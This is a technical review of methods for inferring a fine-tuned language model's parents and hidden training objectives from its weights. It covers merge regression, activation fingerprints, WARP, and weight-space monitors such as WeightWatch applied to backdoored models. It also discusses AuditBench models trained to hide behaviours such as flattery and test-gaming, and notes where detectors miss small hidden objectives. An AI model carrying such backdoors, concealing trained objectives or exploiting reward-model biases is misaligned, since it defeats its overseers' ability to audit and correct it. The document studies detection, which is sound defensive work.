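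The tool was tested on two merges whose creators had published the recipes. NeuralPipe-7B is a slerp merge of two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, in proportions that change with depth. In the attention layers, one parent's share starts at 0, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and ends at 1. In the MLP layers, which process each token separately, the same parent's share goes the opposite way, from 1 to 0.

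The layer-by-layer estimates had a correlation with the published curves of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLP layers. The largest attention error was 0.048. The main MLP error was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical, so nearly any proportions would fit.

A single fit to the whole model gave 0.644 and 0.356, but both published curves average exactly 0.5. The figures probably differ because least squares gives more influence to layers where the parents differ most. For a merge that varies by layer, an investigator should report the curves.

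The other merge, Monarch-7B, combined three models using a mixture of DARE and TIES. Hugging Face's *Monarch-7B* page lists their weights as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA recovered weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and −0.01 for the base model.

The recovered coefficients were this accurate even though two of the parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, and the tool warned that such a split is poorly identified. Similar candidates made the answer very fragile in the three-weight example, but modelDNA fits about half a million entries, so random errors mostly cancel. Random noise with the same norm as a task vector would change a coefficient by only about 1/√500,000, or 0.0014. The correlation of 0.987 multiplies this by about six, to 0.009, which is close to the largest actual error of 0.011.

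An incomplete candidate list causes errors that aren't random and so don't cancel in this way. For AlphaMonarch-7B, a later model descended from Monarch, the regression put a coefficient of 1.000 on Monarch and about 0 on the decoys when the candidates were Monarch and two decoys. When the list contained more distant ancestors but not Monarch, the regression spread the coefficients among them and gave one grandparent 0.44. Bin Adil and Aamir call this ancestry bleed-through and warn that such coefficients are not a recipe.

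Even the better list may have lacked the immediate parent. According to *AlphaMonarch-7B* (2024), a page from a model-hosting company, the developer made the model by applying DPO to NeuralMonarch-7B. If so, the coefficient of 1.000 would mean that Monarch was the closest candidate and that later training changed the weights too little to affect the fit.

Two published recipes, both for merges of Mistral-7B models, are a small test, but they show that the regression can work on real merges, including one that isn't exactly linear.

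### Deciding whether a model is a merge at all

The regression returns coefficients for any model, even one that isn't a merge. The similarity between the target and its reconstruction is a poor test of whether the target is a merge, because all the models share a base and almost any combination of them looks similar to the target. For NeuralPipe, the cosine similarity was 0.99996.

modelDNA instead compares the best mixture with the best single candidate. Its statistic, the gain, is the share of the single candidate's residual that the mixture removes. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge that somebody fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tuned model that shares a base with the candidates scores about 0.25, although it is not a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30, just above that level.

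NeuralPipe passed with a gain of 0.78. Monarch's gain was 0.219, so the tool labelled it ambiguous even though its estimated merge coefficients were nearly right. The gain was low because two of Monarch's parents are so alike that replacing one model with a mixture helps less than usual, and because DARE's random deletions leave noise that no combination of parents can fit. Lowering the threshold to include Monarch would also make the tool label ordinary fine-tuned models as merges. The gain measures the evidence of a merge, so a low gain doesn't mean the coefficients are wrong.

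Bin Adil and Aamir attribute the 0.25 to chance, since an irrelevant second parent always reduces the residual a little. But with half a million entries and one extra coefficient, chance would reduce it far less. If the gain uses squared lengths, geometry is a better explanation. Suppose three models have task vectors of length 1, all at right angles. The squared distance from the first vector to either of the others is 2, but to their midpoint it is 1.5. Averaging the two unrelated candidates therefore removes a quarter of the squared residual.

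By the same calculation, three unrelated candidates would remove a third, which is above the threshold. Adding the base to the list avoids this false signal because the base, at a squared distance of 1, is closer than any average of the candidates. An investigator should therefore include the base whenever possible.

If a model does pass the test, the residual may contain evidence of later training. Suppose that after the merge in the first example, further fine-tuning added (0, 0, 0.3). The regression gives 0.62 and 0.46 and leaves a residual of (−0.07, −0.11, 0.22). The residual points in roughly the same direction as the added change but doesn't capture all of it, because the candidates' coefficients absorbed the part that resembled their task vectors. They could likewise absorb part of a hidden objective added after a merge.

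The regression also can't separate the training objectives within a single parent. If a developer trained one parent on both maths and product recommendations, the recipe has a single coefficient for both.

### Fingerprints that name sources without proportions

Comparing weights position by position fails if somebody has reordered a model's internal neurons, which doesn't affect any output as long as the next layer is changed to match. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, can also leave the two models with matrices of different sizes. Some researchers therefore compare the models' internal activations when both process the same text.

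Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*REEF*, 2024) compared two models by running 200 test sentences through each and recording the activations in one layer. For each model, they calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of sentences, then measured how well the two models' patterns of similarity agreed, using a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). The score stayed at 1 after they reordered the neurons, while the cosine similarity between the weights fell to 0.

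Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, compared models using 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "never" and "always" in a sentence about parallel lines. For each pair, they measured how changing the word affected each model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words. They kept the three largest singular values of each change in attention and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the models were.

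Both studies tested their method on EvoLLM-JP-7B, a weighted merge of three models.

| Parent | REEF score | AttnDiff score |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa-gamma-7b-v1 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| WizardMath-7b-1.1 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Abel-7b-002 | 0.937 | 0.9996 |

All the scores are high, so both methods link the merge to each of its parents. But the scores are not proportions, since they don't add up to one, and Abel has the lowest score by one method and the highest by the other. AttnDiff was even less informative about proportions in a test of eight merging recipes, where every merged model scored at least 0.998 against both reference models.

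High scores may also be weaker evidence of a shared origin than the original studies suggested. In *REEF*, models unrelated to Llama-2-7B scored 0.24 on average, and *ATTNDIFF* reported similarly low figures. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven model families, mostly newer, and got very different results.

| Method | Average score, related models | Average score, unrelated models | Unrelated pairs scoring below 0.5 |
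|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 28.6% |

Part of the reason is that CKA is biased upward when there are few test sentences and many activations. With 200 samples, two sets of 8,192 random activations scored 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. But unrelated trained models still scored 0.61 to 0.80 after the correction. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn similar representations, so the score can be high without shared ancestry.

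They propose their own method, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer. It separated every related pair of models from every unrelated pair in their test, but it too gives only one similarity score per pair, not the proportion each parent contributed to a merge.

Such fingerprints could help an investigator find candidate parents, especially when someone may have reordered the weights. To estimate how much each parent contributed, the investigator still needs the weight differences, computed after undoing any reordering.

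### Models whose parents never existed

A jointly trained model has no parents to download. The investigator could create substitutes by fine-tuning the base model on each suspected objective separately, then use the resulting models' task vectors as candidates. The calculation would be the same, but it assumes that the target is a sum of the candidates, and joint training usually doesn't produce the sum of the separate updates.

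The coefficients may still look perfect when the fit is poor. In the small layer from the previous section, regressing the joint update on the two separate task vectors gives coefficients of exactly 1 and 1, as if the update were their sum, but the two vectors account for only 36% of its squared length. Subtracting A's task vector from the jointly trained model would leave the other 64% in place. For substitute parents, the size of the residual therefore matters more than how plausible the coefficients are.

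A coefficient near zero is also hard to interpret. Two LoRA adapters trained on the same data from different random starts can be almost at right angles, so an investigator's substitute may fail to match the developer's update even when it was trained on the correct objective. An actual merge avoids this problem because the target contains the exact parent, including the random effects of its training.

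Distillation removes even the indirect link between two models' weights. A student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs without receiving any of its weights. If the teacher has a different architecture, there is no weight difference to use as a candidate. Bin Adil and Aamir state that neither modelDNA nor any other method based on weights can detect distillation.

FuseLLM-7B, for example, combines Llama-2-7B with two other models through their output probabilities instead of their weights. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama's, but 0.02 and 0 with those of the other two. REEF scores those two models at 0.67 and 0.62 and counts this as a successful identification, but unrelated models averaged 0.73 in the later comparison.

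AttnDiff's tests on distilled models don't fill this gap because they compared each student with the model it started from. The scores were all at least 0.987. One student started as Qwen2.5-14B and learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The test compared it with Qwen, so the high score shows that the student still resembled its base after distillation, but gives no evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher.

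## Estimating the blend from data samples or reference models

An investigator without candidate parents can try to estimate the proportions of the blend from samples of the kinds of data that the developer probably used. The investigator can also use reference models trained on known objectives to learn how each objective tends to change the weights.

### How WARP reads proportions from gradients

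WARP, a method by Huang and colleagues, needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and a few thousand examples labelled by domain, such as maths or shopping. It measures how far training on each example would have pushed the weights in the direction fine-tuning took.

The method first interpolates between the two models. It builds 15 intermediate models on the straight line

θ_α = θ_base + αΔ

with α between 0 and 1. These stand in for the checkpoints that the developer did not publish.

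Next comes a projection. At each intermediate model, the investigator computes the gradient g of an example's loss. Training on that example would move the weights along −g, and the change still to come is v = θ_finetuned − θ_α. The example's score is

−g · v / ‖v‖

For example, suppose the remaining change is (3, 4), which has length 5. A maths example with −g = (1, 2) scores (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2. A shopping example with −g = (2, −1) has an equally long gradient but scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

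In the third step, WARP rescales the scores at each intermediate model to run from 0 to 1, then averages them within each domain. This gives a table with one row per domain and one column per intermediate model.

The last step turns the table into proportions, and there are two versions of it. The unsupervised version averages each row into a single score s and applies a softmax:

share of domain k = exp(s_k/c) / Σ exp(s_j/c)

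The constant c controls how uneven the estimated blend is. With average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a c of 1 gives shares of 55% and 45%, while a c of 0.1 gives 88% and 12%. The scores do not determine c, so the investigator has to choose it.

In the supervised version, the investigator fine-tunes the base model on many blends with known proportions, computes the table for each resulting model, and trains a small neural network to predict the proportions from the table.

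On a straight line, the remaining change always points along Δ, so an example's score is the rate at which its loss falls along that line. Averaged over the whole line, the score equals the example's total fall in loss between the base and the fine-tuned model, divided by the length of Δ. Apart from the rescaling, the unsupervised version therefore uses only information available from running the two models on the examples, without computing gradients. The supervised version can also use how the rate of fall varies along the line.

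### How accurate the estimates were

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small, older language models, BERT and GPT-2, with four public text datasets. They treated each dataset's class labels as its domains: three relations between sentences, four news topics, five levels of review sentiment and ten question topics. For each dataset they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned both models on 5,000 examples from each mixture. They then estimated each mixture's proportions using 2,500 other examples.

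They compared WARP with membership inference, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. Their version counted an example as a member if its loss had fallen by more than a threshold, and used the share of members in each domain to estimate the mixture. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between a domain's estimated and true share, so 0.10 means an average error of 10 percentage points per domain. For WARP, the table shows the best result among the interpolation methods.

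| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess (equal shares) | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, unsupervised | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, supervised | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| WARP, supervised, with real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Supervised WARP had the lowest average error on both models. Based on these averages, its advantage over membership inference was 27% and 26%, less than the 35% and 30% stated in the paper's text. Membership inference was still more accurate on two of the four datasets for each model. For GPT-2, supervised WARP's error was only about a third lower than that of a uniform guess.

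The unsupervised version is much weaker evidence that weights reveal proportions. On BERT it did worse than membership inference, which is unsurprising if both mostly measure the fall in loss. With GPT-2 and news topics, even the best interpolation method had an error of 0.175 to 0.193, depending on the length of training, compared with 0.179 for a uniform guess. An investigator who could not train reference models would have gained almost nothing over guessing in that case.

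Real checkpoints gave worse results than the artificial ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that minibatch noise and changes in the learning rate make the real path harder to interpret. The small network was trained on only 32 mixtures at a time and predicted the other eight, so smoother inputs may well have helped it.

Switching from linear interpolation to slerp raised the unsupervised error on GPT-2 from 0.130 to 0.264, which is worse than random guessing (0.204). This is harder to explain, because slerp's arc is almost straight between such similar models and should give nearly the same scores as linear interpolation. The estimates may depend heavily on details of the calculation that have little to do with the training data.

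Class labels are also an odd stand-in for domains. If the models learned to predict the labels, as is usual with these datasets, a model trained mostly on sports stories will answer "sports" more often. Its answers may therefore reveal the proportions of its training data without anyone examining the weights. That would make the test easier, though it was hard in other ways because examples with different labels in one dataset share a format and much of their vocabulary.

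Each model was trained with one loss throughout, so the experiments tested whether WARP can recover shares of data, not a mix of training objectives. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line is a useful substitute for the path a model takes through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty, because a prompt has no loss of its own. To compute a gradient, the investigator would need to know the reward and generate answers to score.

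### Estimates cover only the domains on the list

WARP gives every listed domain a share, and the shares always add up to 100%. If shopping is left off the list, WARP divides the whole total among the remaining domains. A regression on known parent models leaves a residual that can reveal a missing candidate, but WARP's estimate has no equivalent check.

Methods for estimating pre-training data have the same limitation. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier attempts to infer a model's mixture from its tokenizer or generated text. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, improved on simple counts of generated text. They trained a classifier to sort the text into listed domains, measured how often it confused each domain with another, and corrected the counts for those mistakes.

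The correction becomes unstable when two domains are alike. Suppose the classifier labels 55% of texts from domain A as A, but also 45% of texts from domain B. If A's true share is a, the share of texts labelled A is

0.55a + 0.45(1 − a) = 0.45 + 0.1a

A count of 52% implies that a is 70%, and a count of 53% implies that a is 80%, so an error of one percentage point in the count changes the estimate of a by ten percentage points.

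Luo and colleagues estimated the training mixture of the language model LLaMA-7B, which included Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and C4, a filtered subset of it. Their estimate overlapped with the true mixture by 95% when the two were listed as one domain, but by only 42% when they were listed separately. Merging similar domains makes the estimate reliable, but the investigator then can't tell them apart, which is a problem if one of them corresponds to a hidden objective.

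A listed domain can be easy to find even when its share is small. The same researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on data that was 5%, 10% or 20% toxic text and, using a classifier with a "toxic" category, estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. Errors of two or three percentage points could still hide an objective with only 1% of the data.

Searching a large corpus avoids the need for a short list of candidates. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a model's weights to select texts from such a corpus, then trains a new model on them. In some cases the new model performed nearly as well as the original. The selected texts may not be the ones the developer used, so they show only what could have produced similar abilities. A hidden objective can appear in the selection only if the corpus contains suitable text.

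### Recognising an objective from reference models

An investigator who suspects a particular objective can train a reference model on it and look for similar weight changes in the target model. Paul's 38 LoRA adapters are a test of this idea under closely matched conditions. They all modify the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and change only the query and value matrices in its attention layers.

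| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers |
| Reversed harmlessness | 8 | DPO with the preferences reversed |
| Reversed helpfulness | 6 | DPO with the preferences reversed |
| Steering | 10 | Activation directions written into the weights |
| Earlier pilot | 4 | DPO |

For each matrix, Paul measured the norm, the stable rank, the spread of the singular values, and how closely the strongest output directions matched those of an average normal adapter. Paul then trained a logistic regression to tell the groups apart using a weighted sum of these measurements.

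AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means the order is always wrong. The AUC was 1.00 for every pair of objectives that Paul compared, including the two reversed preferences. A classifier trained to tell DPO adapters from normal ones had an AUC of 0.00 on the steering adapters.

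The comparison of the two reversed preferences is the most informative, because the runs had identical settings and differed only in their data. But its test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, as the group sizes suggest, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Paul also reports an AUC of 0.50 from query matrices alone and 0.83 from value matrices alone, and infers that the value matrices identify the objective. But a three-to-two split gives only six pairs, so these AUCs would mean that three and five pairs were ranked correctly.

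The test adapters were also closely related to the training adapters. Every DPO run used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and the runs for one objective differed mainly in length, from 50 to 2,000 steps. A test adapter may therefore have been little more than a training adapter trained for more or fewer steps. Classifying it correctly doesn't show that the classifier would work on adapters trained for the same objective with different examples and a different seed.

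The same problem affects Paul's observation that the main direction of variation among the DPO adapters separates the two objectives. Paul also lists 14 adapters in that analysis in one place and 18 in another. The difference may be the four pilot adapters, which Paul reports excluding from the main analyses.

A classifier could separate the normal adapters from the others by detecting the training method, since the normal adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the others from DPO or steering. Adapters trained by DPO on ordinary, unreversed preferences would have shown whether it did, but the experiment had none.

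The AUC of 0.00 means that every steering adapter looked less altered than every DPO adapter, but the steering adapters might still not pass as normal. They also broke the model, which repeated tokens instead of writing sentences. GPT-4o, which Paul used as a second judge, rated none of 300 answers as harmful. A fairer test would use a second training method that produces the same behaviour in a working model. The result is still a good reason not to trust a classifier on adapters made by a method it wasn't trained on.

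### Testing on unfamiliar data

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, maths, non-English text and creative writing. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify an adapter's domain when the adapter's dataset was held out of the classifier's training, a kind of test that Paul's study lacks.

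From the weights, the classifier was right 42% of the time, against 20% for chance. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for two adapters coming from each dataset, runs from 19% to 64%, so this result might be luck. When the task was to recognise a dataset the classifier had already seen, accuracy from the weights was 100%, even for further adapters that Rane trained on fresh samples from the same datasets. A classifier can therefore recognise familiar datasets perfectly while having learned little about what they have in common.

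Rane's weight measurements included sizes and singular values but not directions, which were the most useful measurements in Paul's study. Adding directions might improve the results, but the measurements would also have to work across different adapter designs. When Rane raised the adapters' rank from 16 to 64, the classifier labelled all five new adapters as medical.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) used far more adapters and trained a neural network on the directions and strengths from each update's SVD. On about 10,000 adapters for an image generator, the network predicted attributes of the faces in the training images with an average AUC of 0.90. On 20,000 language adapters, the AUC for predicting emotions in the training text was only 0.61. Each of these language adapters had been trained on a single short text, so it contained little information to recover.

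The network was also uneven at finding adapters trained for the same task. Han and colleagues had trained it on adapters for easy science questions. Its search score was 99 out of 100 for harder science questions but 25 for maths problems, where simply comparing cosine similarities scored 33.

Varying the training settings makes such tests more realistic. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which studies how to screen image-model adapters for child sexual abuse material, varied the learning rate, rank, optimiser and captions of its harmless reference adapters, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by learning one combination of settings. Reference models for detecting hidden objectives need the same variety, because a developer with a hidden objective is unlikely to have used the investigator's settings.

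### Reference models for blends

Each of Paul's main adapters had a single objective, and Paul notes that nobody knows whether the signatures of mixed objectives combine linearly. Some measurements, such as stable rank, don't. In the small matrix from the first section, the contributions of A and B each have a stable rank of 1, and their sum has a stable rank of 1.1. If their input directions were at right angles, the sum would have a stable rank of 2. The same two signatures can therefore produce different results, depending on how the objectives overlap.

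The obvious remedy is to train the reference models on blends, as the supervised version of WARP does. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) did this to estimate the share of female patients in the medical conversations a model was trained on. They trained five or six reference models at each of seven shares, from 20% to 80%, and measured how often each model used certain words. They then fitted a regression to predict the share from the word frequencies.

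For one version of Llama, the average errors were 7 to 11 percentage points when the developer had trained the model only to produce the doctor's answers, and 0 to 7 points when the developer had trained it on whole conversations. The difference is probably because patients mention their sex more often than doctors do. The true shares were 30%, 50% and 70%, all among the seven used for the reference models, so the task was easier than estimating an arbitrary share.

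The reference models also had to start from the right base model. In a further test on models trained to produce answers, Huang, Yadav and colleagues used reference models built on a different version of Llama. With true shares of 30% and 70%, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, which is no better than always guessing 50%.

These estimates came from the models' outputs. The same approach could use weight measurements, but both versions need many more reference models as the number of objectives grows. In steps of 10%, there are 66 ways to divide the training data between three objectives and 1,001 ways to divide it between five. Averaging out the effect of random starts takes several runs for each division. A regression can predict the measurements for many of the divisions that weren't tried, but only if the measurements change smoothly with the proportions.

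### Directions for single traits

Reference models can also supply a direction in weight space. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one task vector from the other:

w = τ₊ − τ₋

The result is a contrastive weight vector. To make the training data, the researchers ask a model simple questions and instruct it to show the trait in one set of answers and its opposite in the other. They remove these instructions before fine-tuning, so the copies learn to behave this way without being told to.

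Subtracting τ₋ from τ₊ is meant to remove whatever the two runs have in common, such as the subject of the questions and the style of the answers. If τ₊ is (4, 1) and τ₋ is (4, −1), then w is (0, 2). The first weight probably reflects the shared material, and the second probably reflects the trait. τ₊ alone would mostly reflect the shared material.

An investigator can then compute the cosine similarity between w and a model's weight difference Δ. The researchers tried this on emergent misalignment, the unrelated misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. They built vectors for "evil" and compared them with the weight differences of models trained on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and of models trained on control datasets. From the cosine similarity, they could tell which kind of dataset each model had trained on, "except for a few weird cases".

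This could be useful because the investigator does not need to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. However, the researchers built some of the evil vectors from emergent-misalignment data, which may resemble the test data in subject or format. The vectors built from questions about personality are a stricter test of whether w represents the trait.

Cosine similarity also gets smaller in a blend. Suppose a hidden objective moves the weights by 1 along w, and maths training moves them by 10 at right angles to w. The cosine similarity between Δ and w is then 1/√101, or about 0.1. Doubling the maths change halves the similarity to about 0.05, although the hidden change is the same size. The projection of Δ on w, which is Δ · w/‖w‖, remains 1. An investigator who suspects a blend should therefore also compare the projection with those of harmless models.

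The method of fine-tuning may matter too. The researchers used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than training all the weights. Nadaf cites a related result by Drake and Eberstadt, who compared a direction for a misaligned persona with the change in a model's activations after training on insecure code. The cosine similarity fell as the LoRA rank increased and became negative when training changed all the weights. In that last case the model didn't adopt the persona, so the negative value may be accurate. But the same data can then give similarities with opposite signs, so the similarity alone doesn't identify the data.

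The researchers themselves describe the cosine similarity as crude and possibly unreliable. They also note that it would miss misalignment that a model reaches by reasoning during use, if training had not encouraged a misaligned persona.

### Why overlapping directions count the same change twice

Given a direction for each suspected objective, projecting Δ onto each one gives that objective's contribution only if the directions are at right angles to each other.

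Suppose objective A moves the weights along (1, 0) and objective B along (0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. If the model trained only on A and moved by 5, its weight change is Δ = (5, 0). The projection of Δ is 5 on A's direction and 4 on B's, so B seems to have contributed almost as much as A, even though the model wasn't trained on B.

Now suppose that A contributed 2 and B contributed 5:

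Δ = 2(1, 0) + 5(0.8, 0.6) = (6, 3)

The projections are 6 on A and 6.6 on B. They add up to 12.6 instead of 7 because each includes the part of the other objective's change that lies along its own direction. This overlap makes A's contribution look three times as large as it was.

Removing the overlap from one direction first gives estimates that depend on the order, and neither order recovers the true amounts, 2 for A and 5 for B. If the investigator projects Δ onto A's direction, subtracts the result and measures the length of what is left, A gets 6 and B gets 3. Starting with B gives 1.2 for A and 6.6 for B.

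Fitting both directions at once recovers the right amounts, a and b, using the same least-squares calculation that finds the coefficients of known parents. Here the second weight gives 0.6b = 3, so b is 5, and the first gives a + 0.8b = 6, so a is 2.

WARP's unsupervised version projects each example separately, so it can double-count in the same way. If training on algebra also lowers the loss on geometry, geometry examples will score well even if the developer used none. The supervised version can learn to correct for this because its reference models show which domains' scores rise together.

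Traits overlap, at least in models' activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (acceptance of correction) tended to point the same way, and away from those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found similar correlations between personality traits. Steering the model became much less effective when the researchers forced all the directions to be at right angles, so they separated only the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Part of the overlap seems to belong to the traits themselves.

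These measurements don't simply transfer to weights. Paul found almost no alignment between the activation directions that distinguished the two objectives and the adapters' main output directions, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.1. An investigator would have to measure the overlap between the weight directions directly.

As with known parents, a joint fit needs a complete list of directions. If an objective's direction is missing, the fit credits the wrong objective with any part of the missing objective's weight change that lies along the listed directions.

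## Splitting a weight difference with no candidates

An investigator who has only the base model and the fine-tuned model can still apply SVD to each matrix of the weight difference. The strongest components often respond to something the model learned in fine-tuning. But they may not each correspond to a single training objective, and in some simple cases they can't.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

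In a linear layer whose weights changed by ΔW, fine-tuning changes the output for an activation a by

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Here σ is a component's singular value, v its input direction and u its output direction.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the output directions to monitor fine-tuned models. Their method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the final MLP matrix. The outputs of these two matrices are added to the activations that pass from one layer to the next. While the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

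The method needs ordinary inputs but no examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. False alarms become rarer as it processes more inputs. For each direction, each of n inputs from the same source is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the newest input has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that this input causes a false alarm is at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs.

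Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger, and on models trained to "unlearn" a subject. The table gives the share of relevant inputs the method had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| Fine-tuning | What it changed | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Backdoor, four kinds of trigger | 100% for each | 0.2–0.4% |
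| LoRA | Backdoor, any of three triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| All weights | Backdoor, two kinds of trigger | 100% for each | 0.6% |
| All weights | Backdoor, any of three triggers | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Backdoor, one trigger | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning (WHP) | Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | Hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning (circuit breaker) | Harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

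The paper summarises the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, omitting the LoRA model's 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this lower result to two of the model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged before the answer began rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%. The common triggers therefore explain little of the final shortfall.

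The backdoors were also a large part of what these models learned. When Zhong and Raghunathan trained all the weights themselves, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. A hidden objective with a small share of the data might not appear among the 20 strongest directions. They had trained an earlier set of such models on poorer data, and those models wrote incoherently. The detection rates for that set were 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger.

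The directions may also track the trigger words rather than the harmful behaviour. For two of the three kinds of trigger, WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt at training step 100, but the backdoors only began to work at around step 250. This is useful for early warning, but it means a direction can reliably detect triggered prompts without being the part of the weights that produces the harmful behaviour.

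The unlearning experiments give better evidence that some directions affect behaviour. Removing flagged directions from the RMU model's activations restored 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on a test of hacking. In the circuit-breaker model, the same intervention combined with a prompt prefix raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. The Harry Potter model resisted this kind of steering, even though WeightWatch detected 91% of the relevant questions.

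### What the directions show in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three public models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran a million conversations through each and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. A language model then wrote a short label for every direction, and the researchers counted keywords in the labels.

Some differences between the models' labels matched differences in their behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in the label, while OLMo had one and Llama two. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji labels and used emojis most often, but the label counts did not predict the large gap between OLMo and Llama. Other labels were too general to be informative, and "multilingual" appeared in about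 half to two-thirds of them.

The number of directions is also a poor guide to the proportions of the training data. The researchers could check this for OLMo by sampling its public data. Maths made up 5 to 8% of the examples and accounted for 15 directions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and accounted for three. Maths was about 50 times as common but had only five times as many directions. Political content made up 2 to 4% and had none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a model can train on data without its behaviour changing much, which is plausible, since OLMo remained weak at maths.

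This kind of audit can reveal a behaviour only if the conversations trigger it. A backdoor direction may be among the strongest in the weights, but if no conversation contains the trigger, the label will describe whatever else lies along that direction.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested whether the same SVD information can identify harmful fine-tuning without running the model on any inputs. A version of the method distinguished harmful from harmless LoRA adapters with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.66. On backdoored adapters the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This version used the query and value matrices, because those were the ones the adapters changed, so it isn't a direct test of WeightWatch. Still, the results suggest that the success in the table depends on comparing the directions with live activations.

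### Test models with known hidden behaviours

Checking whether a component matches an objective requires models whose objectives are known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B and a further set from the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes only the known tests.

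The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained one group on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Both methods produced rank-64 LoRA adapters.

The models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them again to conceal the behaviour. An automated system provoked confessions, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing. The researchers trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained others with KTO, which uses both good and bad examples, and used the original confessions as the bad ones. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of concealing them gives 56 models.

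For this second stage, the researchers froze the behaviour adapter, trained a new adapter and added the two together:

Δ = Δ_behaviour + Δ_concealment

The weight difference is therefore the exact sum of two known parts, although the second depends on the first, as in any staged training. The second part also reflects more than concealment, because its training data included demonstrations of the hidden behaviour.

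In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a more complicated test model. They trained it to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. For example, reward models supposedly prefer Python variables written in camelCase, and numbers with a decimal place, even in advice to do "15.0 push-ups". The researchers taught the model about the biases through synthetic documents, then trained it adversarially to conceal its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams of human investigators still found the objective.

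It is debatable whether this model has 52 objectives or only one, pleasing reward models. Splitting the weight difference into 52 components or into one could be reasonable, depending on what the investigator wants to remove.

### Keeping only the strongest component

SVD rank truncation is a simple method that keeps only the strongest component of each matrix in the weight difference, adds the result to the base model and questions the new model. The AuditBench adapters motivated this method because most of their matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The strongest component's share of the squared norm is 1 divided by the stable rank, so it is at least half in these matrices.

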